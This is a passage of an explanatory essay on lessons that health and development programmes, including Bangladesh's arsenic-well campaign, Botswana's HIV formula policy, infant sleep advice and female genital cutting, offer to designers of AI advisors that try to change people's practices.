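# What health and development programmes teach about AI advisors that try to change people's behaviour

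## Why aid and health programmes are a guide to AI advice

Health and development programmes have tried for generations to change everyday practices that outsiders judged harmful, from how newborns are fed to the age at which girls marry. A practice is something that people in a group do regularly and often expect of one another. AI advisors, meaning conversational AI systems that advise people on what to do, now advise on the same practices, sometimes because somebody set them that task and often because a user mentioned one. The programmes left a long record of what worked and what did damage, and much of it, though not all, applies to AI advice.

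Suppose a woman in Lahore asks a chatbot how to get her three-week-old son to sleep for more than an hour at a time. She adds that her mother-in-law gives him a little honey every evening, as the family has always done with newborns. Honey can carry the spores that cause infant botulism, a rare and dangerous paralysis, and paediatricians advise against it before the first birthday. She asked only about sleep, so the chatbot could answer just that question, add a sentence of warning about the honey, or open with the honey and press her to stop it. If the chatbot doesn't mention the honey, the baby remains at risk, but pressing her may start a quarrel that a young mother cannot win in a house where she does not make the rules.

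Remarks like hers are probably common. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that when the company gave early testers a separate space for health, more than 70% of their health conversations took place outside it. For example, people mentioned a food allergy while planning meals. Women also ask on behalf of others more than men do. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied conversations donated by users in four countries and found that about 9% of women's health conversations in Pakistan concerned a dependent, compared with 4% of men's.

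What the advisor may properly do depends a good deal on who raised the matter. If the mother had asked whether honey is safe, her request would have given the advisor a mandate, meaning something that entitles it to try to change a practice. But she asked about sleep, so the advisor would be volunteering a correction about honey. Its mandate to do so has to come from somewhere else, most plausibly from the protection of a baby who cannot speak for himself.

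Suppose a health charity runs the chatbot and has instructed it, in text the mother never sees, to get families to give newborns only breast milk. The charity is then the operator, which means the organisation that deploys an AI advisor and may give it hidden instructions. It has chosen the aim before the mother types anything. A project in Cameroon was similar, except that a nurse spoke with the patient. Behavioral Scientist's *How Behaviorally Informed Technologies Are Shaping Global Aid* reports that the economist Susan Athey's team gave hospital nurses an AI assistant that structured their conversations about contraception and made personalised recommendations, and that uptake of long-acting methods tripled.

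An AI advisor can also push users in a direction that nobody chose as a goal for them. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined what a chatbot told patients at a Chinese hospital before they saw a doctor. The chatbot attached cautions to 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine and recommended it without reservation in 3.8%, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of liability, and note that OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among the aims of model behaviour. That explanation is plausible, but a model trained on mainstream medical writing might caution against herbal remedies anyway. Either way, patients who came to discuss their symptoms also got advice against a customary form of medicine.

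### Six terms for influence

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. It is honest when the reasons are true and the aim is open, as when the chatbot tells the mother about the spores and says plainly that it recommends giving up the honey. Manipulation influences people by bypassing or corrupting their reasoning, for example through a made-up story about a baby who died in the next street, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. Coercion makes someone comply through force, or through a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative, as when a clinic refuses to vaccinate the child until the family gives up the honey. A chatbot can rarely coerce anyone unless it controls access to a benefit.

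A nudge changes how options appear without removing any of them or making them much harder or more expensive to choose. A feeding plan that leaves out honey until month twelve is a nudge if the mother is free to edit it. Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. The word doesn't fit the Lahore case well, because the baby is the one at risk. It would fit better if the mother were taking a risky tonic herself.

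Cultural overreach means judging one culture's practices wrong by another culture's values, without adequate reason or standing. Warning the mother about botulism is hardly overreach, but telling her to stand up to her mother-in-law, on the grounds that parents alone should decide how to raise a child, may well be. That advice could be honest and still be overreach, so an advisor that avoids manipulation may still be open to objection.

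### How to read a trial

Much of the evidence on both programmes and AI advisors comes from randomised trials, in which researchers assign people or groups by chance either to receive an intervention or to go without it as a control group. Trials need a control group because practices change even without the intervention, for example as babies grow older or governments run campaigns. If the two groups differ only by chance at the start, a later difference too large for chance to explain was caused by the intervention.

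The hospital study by Chen and colleagues is a useful specimen. It ran for a month and covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits. The researchers first divided the doctors at random. Among patients who had booked with doctors in one group, a random half got access to the chatbot before the appointment; patients of the remaining doctors got none. This made it possible to compare patients who saw the same doctor, and also to check whether doctors who met chatbot users began to treat everyone else differently. (They did not.)

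Access to the chatbot lowered the share of patients who received any prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87% to roughly 82%, which is a relative fall of about 5%. Diagnostic testing rose by only 2.7 points, but from a baseline of 23%, so the relative rise was about 12%. A reader needs the baseline to see both the absolute and the relative change. Behavioral Scientist's account of the Cameroon project gives a tripling but no baseline, which could mean a rise from 2% of women to 6% or from 20% to 60%.

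Those hospital figures describe the effect of *offering* the chatbot, and only 17% of the patients with access used it. Dividing the effect of the offer by that share (4.6 / 0.17) gives an estimated effect of *using* it of about 27 percentage points, which is the figure Chen and colleagues report. This calculation assumes that the offer had no effect on people who ignored it. The estimate also applies only to patients who take up such an offer, who in this hospital were more often young, male and employed. For an operator who wants to know how a rollout would affect a whole population, 4.6 points is the more relevant figure, since 27 is closer to the effect on someone who uses the chatbot.

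Many outcomes have no natural unit. Researchers who measure support for a custom on a questionnaire usually report a standardised effect size, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

d = (average with the intervention − average in the control group) / standard deviation

If support falls by 5 points on a 100-point scale and scores have a standard deviation of 25, the effect size (d) is −0.2. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When scores follow a bell curve, a fall of this size moves the average person to about the 42nd percentile of the control group. The rule of thumb doesn't measure importance. A small shift in a practice that kills may matter more than a large shift in one that only annoys health workers, and attitudes may shift without changing the practice.

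That last gap, between what people intend and what they do, is wide enough to mislead. In the survey part of the hospital trial, patients with chatbot access expressed less intention to follow their doctor's advice. But the hospital's records showed no material change in whether they kept appointments, bought the medicines or completed the tests. The survey samples were small and several of the estimates were imprecise, so the contrast is tentative. Still, a researcher with only the survey would have reported a fall in compliance that the records did not show. Similarly, a mother who tells a chatbot that she will stop giving honey has only expressed an intention, and her mother-in-law has not expressed one at all.

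### What the two settings share

Health and development programmes and AI advisors are both outsiders offering knowledge that the other person lacks or cannot easily check. Programmes usually also have power because they provide money, food or medicine, which an AI advisor seldom does. An AI advisor's power comes from being free and available when no clinician is, such as at midnight. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that in low- and middle-income countries, where clinicians are scarce, a chatbot's advice is more likely to replace professional care than to add to it.

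Both also work at a scale where small errors add up. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The number of distinct people may be lower, because OpenAI can count someone more than once if they use multiple accounts, devices or browser cookies, as its 2025 study acknowledged (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*). Rijo's (2026) analysis of OpenAI's usage files, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, found that practical guidance, which includes health and fitness, tutoring and how-to questions, had become the largest category, at 28.1% of consumer requests in September 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that OpenAI counted more than 300 million people a week asking health questions in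 July, up from 230 million in January.

These users are spread unevenly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, judged that adoption probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, where most development programmes work. Growth there starts from a low base, but OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that relative growth since July 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index.

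Aid programmes and AI advisors both get weak feedback, and this similarity should worry designers most. A family in an aid programme does not pay for it and usually cannot cancel it. The staff answer to a donor, who may live on another continent and who reads reports the staff wrote. An AI user can at least close the chat, but she may never learn that the advice was bad, or may learn too late and tell nobody. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that such failures happen in private conversations, where clinicians, relatives and regulators do not see them.

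### Where they differ

Aid and health programmes usually work in public. A health worker visits a courtyard, neighbours see who attends, and a village can agree to change together. This matters for social norms, which are practices that people keep up partly because they expect others to follow them and to disapprove of those who do not. A private chat with an AI advisor can inform one mother, but it cannot by itself show her that other families on the street have changed too. Privacy can also help, because some people will type a question they would never ask a nurse who knows their family.

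The user usually starts the conversation with an AI advisor. This gives the advisor a better claim to speak than an uninvited campaign has, at least on the matter the user raised, but it also affects who gets the advice. Farmers who must seek out a chatbot will tend to be the motivated and better-off ones, according to *Applying AI to improve your program?*, an essay by the development research organisation IDinsight. Field officers, who number one for every 1,800 to 10,000 farmers in sub-Saharan Africa, also often favour prosperous and well-connected farmers. An AI advisor can also start the conversation, much as a visiting health worker does. OpenAI's *Health privacy policy* allows for proactive updates, for example when new medical records arrive.

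A programme may need months to rewrite a leaflet, whereas a chatbot can produce a new explanation for each person in seconds. But the chatbot may have less information to adapt to. IDinsight describes nutrition workers in rural Bangladesh who learned to address husbands and mothers-in-law differently according to who held power in the household. A chatbot has only what the user has typed, and it may not use even that. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied 15,555 health conversations from 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They had another AI model score the replies for safety, first with only the recent conversation and then with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier ones. Without the profile, roughly one conversation in five was rated high-risk. With it, the share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had looked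 safe were rated unsafe for that particular person.

I would treat the direction of that result as firmer than its size.

An AI model rather than a clinician judged the conversations. Each conversation took the score of its worst reply, so long conversations had more chances to fail. The participants were paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing site, and the conversations ended in February 2026, before the current models came out.

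Finally, one model advises many cultures at once. According to OpenAI's June 2026 figures, more than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English. A flaw in a widely used model can appear everywhere in the same week, whereas a programme that misjudges a district does its harm only there. The flaw can also differ between languages. Behavioral Scientist reports that when a World Bank project used ChatGPT as a tutor, the model assigned harder practice problems to girls than to boys in English and did the reverse in Hindi. A team that tested only in English would have corrected the bias in the wrong direction for Hindi speakers.

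Programmes and AI advisors also differ in how much people trust them, and programmes may have the advantage. In IDinsight's surveys in the Philippines, people consistently ranked the local health worker as their most trusted source of health information and "the internet" last. Those surveys cannot show whether people see a chatbot as part of the internet or as something more like an acquaintance.

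All this limits what a designer can borrow from programmes. They are the closest guide when an operator has set a goal of changing behaviour, because they share that goal. When a user simply asks a question, a good pharmacist is probably a better model. The reasons families keep a practice and the ways correction goes wrong should carry over fairly well to AI advice, but effect sizes should not, because what a trusted neighbour achieved over a year of visits doesn't predict what a chatbot would achieve.

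### The designer's questions, in order

The order matters because an early mistake spoils the later work. For example, a message that recommends a more dangerous alternative does more harm if it is persuasive.

1. Is the practice harmful, to whom and how badly, and is the alternative safer where this user lives?
2. Why do people keep the practice, and what would a family lose by giving it up?
3. Whose decision is it, and does the advisor have a mandate to raise the matter if nobody asked?
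4. Which of the advisor's assumptions about families, bodies or authority belong to one culture only?
5. Are the reasons true and the aim open, or does the advice work only as long as the user does not notice how?
6. Which method fits the reason people keep the practice? Information will do little for a mother who already knows the risk and has no say.
7. How might the attempt backfire, by increasing the harm or causing a new one, and who would bear the cost?
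8. How will the operator find out whether people ended up better off, given that the users who fare worst may never write back?

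## Checking that the practice is harmful and the alternative safer

Advice to give up a practice assumes that the practice does harm and that its replacement will do less. Health programmes have often had good evidence about the harm but very little about the replacement. Campaigns in Bangladesh and Botswana, for example, each responded to a real danger but exposed children to another one.

### Arsenic in the wells of Bangladesh

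Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the government of Bangladesh, UNICEF, the World Bank and other donors paid for about 8.6 million shallow tubewells, narrow pipes with a hand pump that bring up groundwater close to the house. Ponds and rivers were spreading cholera and other diarrhoeal diseases, and at least 94% of rural people switched from them to the wells. Tests in the 1990s showed that much of the groundwater contained arsenic, a slow poison linked to cancer and heart disease. From 1999, a national campaign tested some five million wells and painted 1.4 million red for unsafe and 3.5 million green for safe. By 2004, about 70% of people reported changing their water source to avoid arsenic.

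This was very successful as persuasion, but its effect on children is less certain. *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* (Buchmann, Field and colleagues, 2019) compares how child deaths changed after 2000 in households with contaminated wells and in households in the same village with clean ones. Arsenic varies so much over short distances that 88% of contaminated wells are within 100 metres of a clean one, so within a village it is close to chance which families had a contaminated well. Events such as a flood or a new clinic affect both groups, so they don't distort the comparison. The researchers tested the wells nearest to 2,862 households in Barisal district and asked about the 12,277 children born there since 1980.

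Relative to their neighbours, children in households with contaminated wells became 5.2 percentage points more likely to die before the age of five, a 46% increase on the comparison group's rate of 11.1%. The estimate without statistical adjustments shows that the death rate fell in both groups, by about 5.8 points in households with clean wells but only about 1.1 points in the others. On this evidence, the campaign deprived families with contaminated wells of most of the improvement their neighbours saw.

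Distance is probably the reason. A pump in the yard gives clean water on demand, while water carried from further away sits in a pot where hands and cups get into it. In another district, families who left a shallow well for a safe one spent fifteen times as long fetching water. The campaign's main alternative was the deep tubewell, which reaches arsenic-free water but costs about $800 to build, compared with $200 for a shallow one. Child deaths rose sharply in households with no deep well within 400 metres, relative to their neighbours, but did not rise measurably in households with several nearby.

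The size of the estimate is open to some doubt. Its margin of error runs from about 1.4 to 8.9 points, and the separate result for deaths in the first year of life could be due to chance. Diarrhoea caused roughly a quarter of under-five deaths at the time. If it alone explains a 46% increase, then for every 100 deaths that would have happened anyway, diarrhoeal deaths must have risen from 25 to 71. Mead (2004), in *Risky Trade-offs*, reported that the epidemiologist Kamalini Lokuge and colleagues had warned that abandoning the wells could increase diarrhoeal disease, but they projected an increase in risk of only about 20%. They were estimating illness, not deaths, which may explain part of the gap. Their warning came five years into the campaign, after most households had switched.

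Later studies have mixed results. *Increase in Diarrheal Disease Associated with Arsenic Mitigation in Bangladesh* (Wu, van Geen and colleagues, 2011) found 26% more diarrhoea among children drinking from shallow wells low in arsenic than among those drinking from shallow wells high in it, so even a neighbour's green well may carry more germs. But *Deep Tubewell Use and Child Diarrhea in Rural Bangladesh* (Goel, Ziade and colleagues, 2026) followed 22,744 households in the Matlab area and found that diarrhoea was 17% less common among children whose families used a deep well than among those using a shallow one. Goel and colleagues suggest that distance explains the contrast with Barisal. In Matlab, 44% of the households using deep wells had one in their own compound, and an earlier study there found an average walk of 63 metres. Mothers may also have adapted, since Ideas for India's *water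 quality awareness and behaviour change* describes research finding that women in contaminated areas breastfed for longer after the campaign and that infant health improved.

The finding on adults looks weaker. Buchmann and colleagues estimated that adults in households with contaminated wells had a 27% higher risk of dying after 2000, and saw no sign that arsenic had been shortening lives before then. But they obtained ages at death for only 53% of households. *Arsenic reduction linked to lower risk of death* (2025), from the US National Institutes of Health, describes a study that followed nearly 12,000 adults in Araihazar for two decades and measured the arsenic in their urine. People whose levels fell from high to low were half as likely to die of chronic disease as people whose levels stayed high. Buchmann and colleagues had objected to earlier research in Araihazar because its villages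 with clean wells were richer, and this difference in wealth may still distort the newer result somewhat. Even so, repeated measurements of the arsenic in each person's body are better evidence than relatives' recollections. Together, the studies support switching when a clean source is close by, but leave real doubt about switching when the source is farther away.

### Infant formula and HIV in Botswana

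HIV can pass from mother to baby in breast milk. The World Health Organization (WHO) at first told women to breastfeed whatever their HIV status, because the risk seemed small. A pooled analysis in 1992 estimated a much higher risk. *I beg you…breastfeed the baby, things changed*, a study of Ugandan mothers, has a table of successive guidelines that shows the advice then turning towards formula. A later guideline recommended formula only if it was acceptable, feasible, affordable, sustainable and safe. Botswana, where a third of pregnant women had HIV in 2005, gave out free formula and advised infected mothers not to breastfeed.

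Researchers tested that choice directly in the Mashi trial, published as *Breastfeeding plus infant zidovudine prophylaxis for 6 months vs formula feeding* (2006). They assigned the babies of 1,200 women with HIV in Botswana by chance either to formula or to six months of breastfeeding, with the antiretroviral drug zidovudine to protect the baby. Converted to rates per 1,000 babies, the results were:

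| Outcome | Formula | Breastfeeding with zidovudine | Difference with formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIV infection by 7 months | 56 | 90 | 34 fewer |
| Death by 7 months | 93 | 49 | 44 more |
| Death or HIV infection by 18 months | 139 | 151 | 12 fewer (could be chance) |

Fewer formula-fed babies were infected with HIV, as advocates of formula had expected, but almost twice as many died in the first seven months as among breastfed babies. The gap in deaths then narrowed, and by 18 months neither group was clearly doing better. The families in the study had regular check-ups from a research team, which ordinary families did not have.

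In early 2006 heavy rains contaminated water across Botswana. Between January and March the health ministry recorded 35,046 cases of childhood diarrhoea and 532 deaths, compared with 9,166 cases and 21 deaths a year earlier, according to *Role of infant feeding and HIV in a severe diarrhoea outbreak* (Clayden, 2007), a conference report on the official investigation. The investigators followed 153 young children in a Francistown hospital, 33 of whom died. Among those under two, 90% had not had breast milk in the two weeks before they fell ill. Nationally, about 35% of infants under six months were not breastfed, though the comparison is rough because older babies are more often weaned. Most of the children tested did not have HIV.

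Infants who died while on the programme's formula had received, on average, 51% of the amount that clinics should have given them. The policy assumed enough formula and clean water, but these infants lacked both.

Conditions elsewhere produced different results. *Survival of Infants Born to HIV-Positive Mothers, by Feeding Modality* reports that in rural Rakai, Uganda, where fewer than 4% of households had tap water, formula-fed infants of mothers with HIV died more than six times as often as breastfed ones. The mothers of the formula-fed infants had received counselling on safe preparation but still could not manage it. Families were not randomly assigned to a feeding method, so other differences between them may have inflated that figure. *Two-Year Morbidity–Mortality and Alternatives to Prolonged Breast-Feeding among Children* reports that in the city of Abidjan, by contrast, deaths did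 not differ significantly between formula-fed infants and those breastfed for a short period.

WHO's next revision reversed the default, advising mothers to breastfeed exclusively unless they met every condition for formula. In 2010 it began to recommend breastfeeding combined with antiretroviral drugs, after trials had shown that treatment could cut transmission through breast milk to below 2%. So the advice changed partly because medicine had improved, not only because the old advice had failed. From June 2012, Botswana's treatment guidelines allowed mothers on treatment to choose breastfeeding (*HIV-exposed children account for more than half of 24-month mortality in Botswana*). WHO (2025) now recommends that even countries that favour formula offer this choice to mothers whose treatment has suppressed the virus.

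### Babies on their fronts

In the other two cases experts addressed a real hazard, but with infant sleep they replaced a safer custom with a more dangerous one. Before the middle of the twentieth century, mothers commonly laid babies on their backs. From 1956 until 1985, the American paediatrician Benjamin Spock's bestselling childcare manual recommended laying them on their fronts, mainly because he thought a baby lying on its back might choke on vomit. The paper *Gender-Affirming Treatment of Gender Dysphoria in Youth* retells this history as a warning about relying on clinical judgement without good evidence.

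Studies in Europe and the United States have since found that sleeping on the front multiplies the odds of sudden infant death by between 2.3 and 13.1, according to *Sudden infant death syndrome prevention*. In a 2005 review, Ruth Gilbert and colleagues concluded that combining the studies available by 1970 would already have pointed to harm. Spock's manual kept the advice for another fifteen years. Gilbert and colleagues estimated that a systematic review in 1970 might have saved more than 10,000 infants in the United Kingdom alone.

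The evidence for back sleeping is still mostly observational. *Effect of sleep position in term healthy newborns* (Priyadarshi, Balachander and Sankar, 2022) reviewed 54 studies, of which 43 were observational. But waiting for a perfect trial before changing the advice would also have led to infant deaths. *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024) notes that sleep-related infant deaths in the United States dropped sharply in the late 1990s, after the advice changed, but that a fifth of American mothers still don't lay their babies on their backs.

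### Comparing a practice with what people will do instead

The planners in Bangladesh and Botswana compared a flawed practice with an ideal alternative. Deep-well water is better than arsenic-contaminated water if the well is nearby, and formula prevents HIV transmission safely if the water is clean and the tins arrive. The sleep advice failed in a related way, because its supporters considered choking but did not count deaths from all causes.

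A programme can find out what people will do instead. *Evaluating Strategies to Reduce Arsenic Poisoning in South Asia*, by Krupoff, Mobarak and van Geen, cites research that rural Bangladeshi households will walk at most 100 to 150 metres for water. A deep well 400 metres away is therefore no alternative for most of them, even if its water is safe. The paper also describes a project that gave families free arsenic filters. The arsenic in people's urine fell at first but returned to its old level within six months, and after a year families had abandoned 95% of the filters.

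A simple sum captures the problem:

change in harm = share who switch × (average risk after switching − risk of the old practice)

Take an invented feeding practice in which 30 babies in every 1,000 die, 10 from the hazard that worries the health ministry and 20 from everything else. The recommended alternative removes that hazard completely. Families who can carry it out properly then lose 20 babies per 1,000. Families with dirty water or too few supplies lose 50, because other infections increase. Suppose all 1,000 families switch and 60% of them manage it properly:

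(0.6 × 20) + (0.4 × 50) = 32 deaths per 1,000

Two more babies would have died, even though the ministry could truthfully report that it had eliminated the hazard. With these numbers, the advice saves lives only if fewer than a third of families end up with the poor version. Better persuasion would cause more deaths here, because if half the families ignored the advice, there would be one extra death instead of two.

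If the advisor first asks about water and supplies, and recommends the switch only to the 600 families who can do it properly, expected deaths among those families fall from 18 to 12. Expected deaths among the other 400 families remain at 12, so the total is 24, six fewer than with no advice and eight fewer than with the same advice to everyone.

The sum counts only deaths, and counts them all equally. But arsenic kills adults after decades, while diarrhoea can kill a toddler within days, and HIV infection in the Mashi trial was a grave outcome even for the babies who survived. An operator has to decide how to weigh such harms and over what period, and should write the decision down, because looking at a narrow outcome or a short period can make almost any advice look good.

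For the mother in Lahore, the comparison is fairly easy because the family can leave out the honey without replacing it. That changes if the grandmother would give the baby sugar water made with unsafe tap water instead. The chatbot can ask what the family would give in place of honey.

### Correct knowledge that does not reach the user

An AI advisor's great advantage over red paint on a pump is that it can ask questions. So far, the evidence on how well models do this is discouraging. *AI for social good*, from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, describes a British trial with hypothetical medical cases. Language models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 95% of cases, compared with 47% for laypeople without the models and 35% for laypeople who used them.

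People with access to a nearly perfect source did worse than people without it. J-PAL attributes this to users leaving out information and models explaining themselves badly. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran the trial with models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, and current ones may well ask better questions. The participants were also reading about somebody else's symptoms, which is harder in some ways than describing one's own. The 12-point gap therefore does not reliably predict how users of a 2026 model would fare, but it is good evidence that testing a model alone cannot replace testing it with users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's analysis of donated conversations suggests that missing personal details remain a problem outside the laboratory.

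Professionals can have similar trouble. J-PAL cites studies in which American physicians and an international group of radiologists diagnosed no more accurately when they used AI tools, even though the tools had outperformed humans on their own. The radiologists gave their own judgement too much weight. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, had a more encouraging result when it built an AI tool into the records system its clinicians already used. Clinicians randomly assigned to receive the tool made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. They could examine the patient and supply the details the tool needed, which a worried parent often cannot do.

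### Guesses, and why one model's error spreads

The model sometimes guesses when it lacks the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often this happens on hard factual questions. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm counts the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. In the firm's autumn 2026 tests, some leading models guessed on more than half of these questions, while others guessed on only a small fraction.

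These are not overall error rates. A model that answered 60% of questions correctly and guessed wrong on half of the rest would be wrong on 20% of all questions. The questions also don't resemble ordinary health queries. But models differ enough on this figure that an operator should look at it as well as at general ability. The outcomes in Barisal and Francistown depended on local facts, such as the distance to the nearest deep well or whether the clinic had formula in stock. No model can learn those facts from its training, so it has to ask about them or say that it doesn't know.

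Outdated facts are a related danger. If a model was trained on decades of text, that text probably includes every version of the guidance on HIV and breastfeeding, even those WHO has withdrawn. A fluent answer may not show which version it follows.

A mistake by an AI model can reach far more patients than a mistake by one health worker. Suppose that each of 1,000 health workers, trained separately, has a 1% chance of believing a particular dangerous rule. About ten will teach it, and a supervisor may notice that their patients do worse than everyone else's. If one model advises all the same patients and has the same 1% chance of having learned the rule, there is a 1% chance that everyone who asks hears it and a 99% chance that nobody does. The average harm is the same, but the worst case is far larger, and there are no neighbouring patients with better advice whose results would reveal the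 error. Asking the model again gives little protection, because the second answer comes from the same training as the first. Models from different companies may also share errors if they learned from the same texts.

Spock's manual shows that a popular book can do something similar. Once somebody finds a mistake, a model is at least quicker to correct than a million printed copies of a book. To find mistakes sooner, an operator can give new advice to a random share of users first. Before giving it to everyone, the operator can compare these users with the rest to see what they do instead of the old practice and what happens to them.

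## Finding out why people keep the practice

The mother in Lahore may go along with giving the baby honey because nobody told her about botulism. Or she may know about it and say nothing, because her mother-in-law would take a refusal as an insult. A chatbot cannot choose useful advice until it has some idea which is true.

It helps to distinguish five reasons people keep a practice. The table gives invented examples of remarks that might point to each one.

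| Reason | What a person might say | What may help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing information | "Everyone gives babies honey. Is there a problem?" | A true and specific explanation |
| Cost or access | "The clean well is twenty minutes away." | A nearer or cheaper alternative |
| Expected disapproval | "My husband's family would never let me forget it." | A change in what others do, or in what the person believes they think |
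| Religious or personal conviction | "Our faith asks this of us." | A conversation on the person's own terms, often with someone who shares the faith |
| A sound reason the outsider has missed | "The clinic runs out of formula every month." | Different advice |

A family in Bangladesh that kept using a red-painted well may have known exactly what the paint meant but had no deep well within walking distance. Campaigners easily assume that people lack information, because information is what campaigners have to offer. The same goes for AI advisors, which can supply little else.

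People's good reasons for keeping a practice are the easiest to overlook, because acting on them looks like ignorance or stubbornness to an outsider. A mother with HIV in Botswana who kept breastfeeding in 2005 was ignoring official advice, but she was probably right to do so if her water was dirty and her clinic was short of formula.

Economists divide the reasons for keeping a practice a little differently. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Changing Culture and Norms in Developing Countries*, treat a practice's appeal as depending on three things: the value a person places on it whatever others do, its material costs and benefits, and the share of other people who do it. Missing information and conviction are easy to confuse because both affect how much a person values the practice. A grandmother who thinks honey is harmless and one who regards it as a blessing may defend it equally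 warmly, but learning about spores will probably change only the first one's mind.

### Five reasons in one practice

Female genital cutting (FGC) is a neutral name for procedures that remove or injure part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. The WHO and many campaigners call it female genital mutilation, and the choice of name is part of a wider dispute about who may condemn the practice. It has no known health benefit and can cause bleeding, infection, infertility and dangerous births. About 200 million women live with its effects. For thirty years researchers have argued about why parents who love their daughters continue the practice, and they have found some support for every reason in the table.

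Information matters to some parents. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe research by the economist Suzanna Khalifa on a radio campaign about the health consequences of cutting, which Egypt's health ministry sponsored from 1994 to 2003. Girls in villages that could receive the signal were 13% less likely to be cut. But they later brought their families a bride price 25% lower, so acting on the health message cost parents money. Khalifa also finds that, across Africa, paying a bride price is associated with a 16% higher likelihood of cutting. This financial motive does not exist everywhere. Gichohi, Kotsadam and colleagues (2025), in *Does it matter what others think?*, cite a study of rural Ethiopian communities that found no significant link between cutting and bride price.

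Religion also matters to some parents. About 30% of the Ethiopian parents in an experiment by Gichohi and colleagues thought that their religion supported the practice. In Sierra Leone, cutting is part of Bondo, the initiation through which girls enter a women's society, learn skills for adult life and form lasting ties. A campaigner who considers only the cutting is asking parents to give up all of that as well, so some programmes keep the ceremony and replace the cut.

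That leaves expected disapproval, which for many years dominated both research and aid spending on FGC.

### Cutting as a coordination problem

In 1996 the political scientist Gerry Mackie compared FGC with footbinding in China and argued that both were coordination problems, in which each family's best choice depends on what other families choose. Parents may dislike cutting and still arrange it because they fear that an uncut daughter will not find a husband. If enough families stopped together, parents would no longer have reason to fear this.

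Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, published in 2015, set out a simple model of this account before testing it. A successful marriage is worth b to a family, and cutting a daughter costs c, which covers her pain and the risks to her health. Families meet at random, and a marriage succeeds only if both follow the same practice. If x is the share of families that cut, the expected results are:

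cutting: (x × b) − c

not cutting: (1 − x) × b

Cutting and stopping are equally good for a family when the share of families that cut is x = (b + c) / 2b. If b is 10 and c is 2, that share is 60%. When everyone cuts, a family that cuts gets 8 and a family that stops alone gets 0, so nobody stops, although every family would get 10 if they all stopped together. Once the share that cuts drops below 60%, a family gets more by stopping than by cutting, and the remaining families stop of their own accord.

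On this account, a campaign only has to persuade a little over 40% of families at the same time and make sure the rest know. Development agencies therefore spent millions of dollars a year on programmes that gathered willing families and held a festival where those families publicly declared that they had stopped.

### The evidence from Sudan

If families are caught in this kind of trap, we would expect almost all of them in a community to cut their daughters, or almost none. Efferson and colleagues looked for that pattern in 45 communities in Gezira state, Sudan, in 2013. Parents may tell an official what they think the official wants to hear, so the researchers relied on a local custom. Families put henna on a young girl's feet only when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. The team combined photographs of the feet of about 2,300 girls starting school with a question doctors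 asked during a routine medical examination.

One community had a rate of 100%. The others had rates between 0 and 100%, and when ranked these rose smoothly, with no gap between communities that cut and communities that don't. To check whether each community contained separate circles of families who married only among themselves, the researchers asked 2,458 adults whether their family would refuse a marriage over cutting. In every community, some said yes and others said no. The researchers also tested 2,260 adults for unspoken associations by pairing drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive and negative words. The scores formed a single cluster, whereas two rival norms should have produced two.

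Sonja Vogt, one of the researchers, concluded in *Female genital cutting is based on private values rather than social norms* (2015) that public declarations may only bring together families who were already inclined to stop, and leave the others unmoved because they value cutting for their own reasons.

The study is strong evidence against an all-or-nothing trap in Gezira but weaker evidence against social pressure in general. Efferson and colleagues say that marriage prospects matter to some of the families. Communities partway through abandoning a practice would also show mixed rates for some years, and data from one cohort of schoolgirls cannot rule out that explanation.

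Families may also differ in how many others must stop cutting before they will. Imagine a village of 100 families. Twenty don't cut whatever their neighbours do, another 20 will stop once at least 15 families have stopped, and the remaining 60 will stop only once at least 60 have. The village settles at 40 families who don't cut and 60 who do. Cutting and non-cutting families live next door to each other, as in Gezira, yet social pressure still determines what most families do. If a programme persuaded 20 more families to stop, the last 40 would stop too.

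Evidence from other countries suggests that the strength of the pressure varies. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe a study in Burkina Faso that found signs of a tipping point in some communities but not in others. They also cite work on 13 West African countries in which differences between households and individuals account for, on average, 87% of the variation in the persistence of FGC. But La Ferrara, Lim and Viviano (2026), in *Estimating Social Norm Complementarities*, find that conformity has a significant effect on cutting in both Sierra Leone and Nigeria. The effect is especially large in Sierra Leone, where girls go through the Bondo initiation together. Cutting there is also linked to child marriage, because initiation in adolescence leads to an early wedding, so a change in one tends to change the other.

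A programme that misunderstands why people keep a practice can cost a great deal and achieve little. The Tipping Point Initiative in rural Bangladesh tried to reduce child marriage by working with girls, parents and neighbours at the same time. A randomised trial in 51 communities, which La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott summarise, found no significant average effect on behaviour.

### When a milder practice leads on to abandonment

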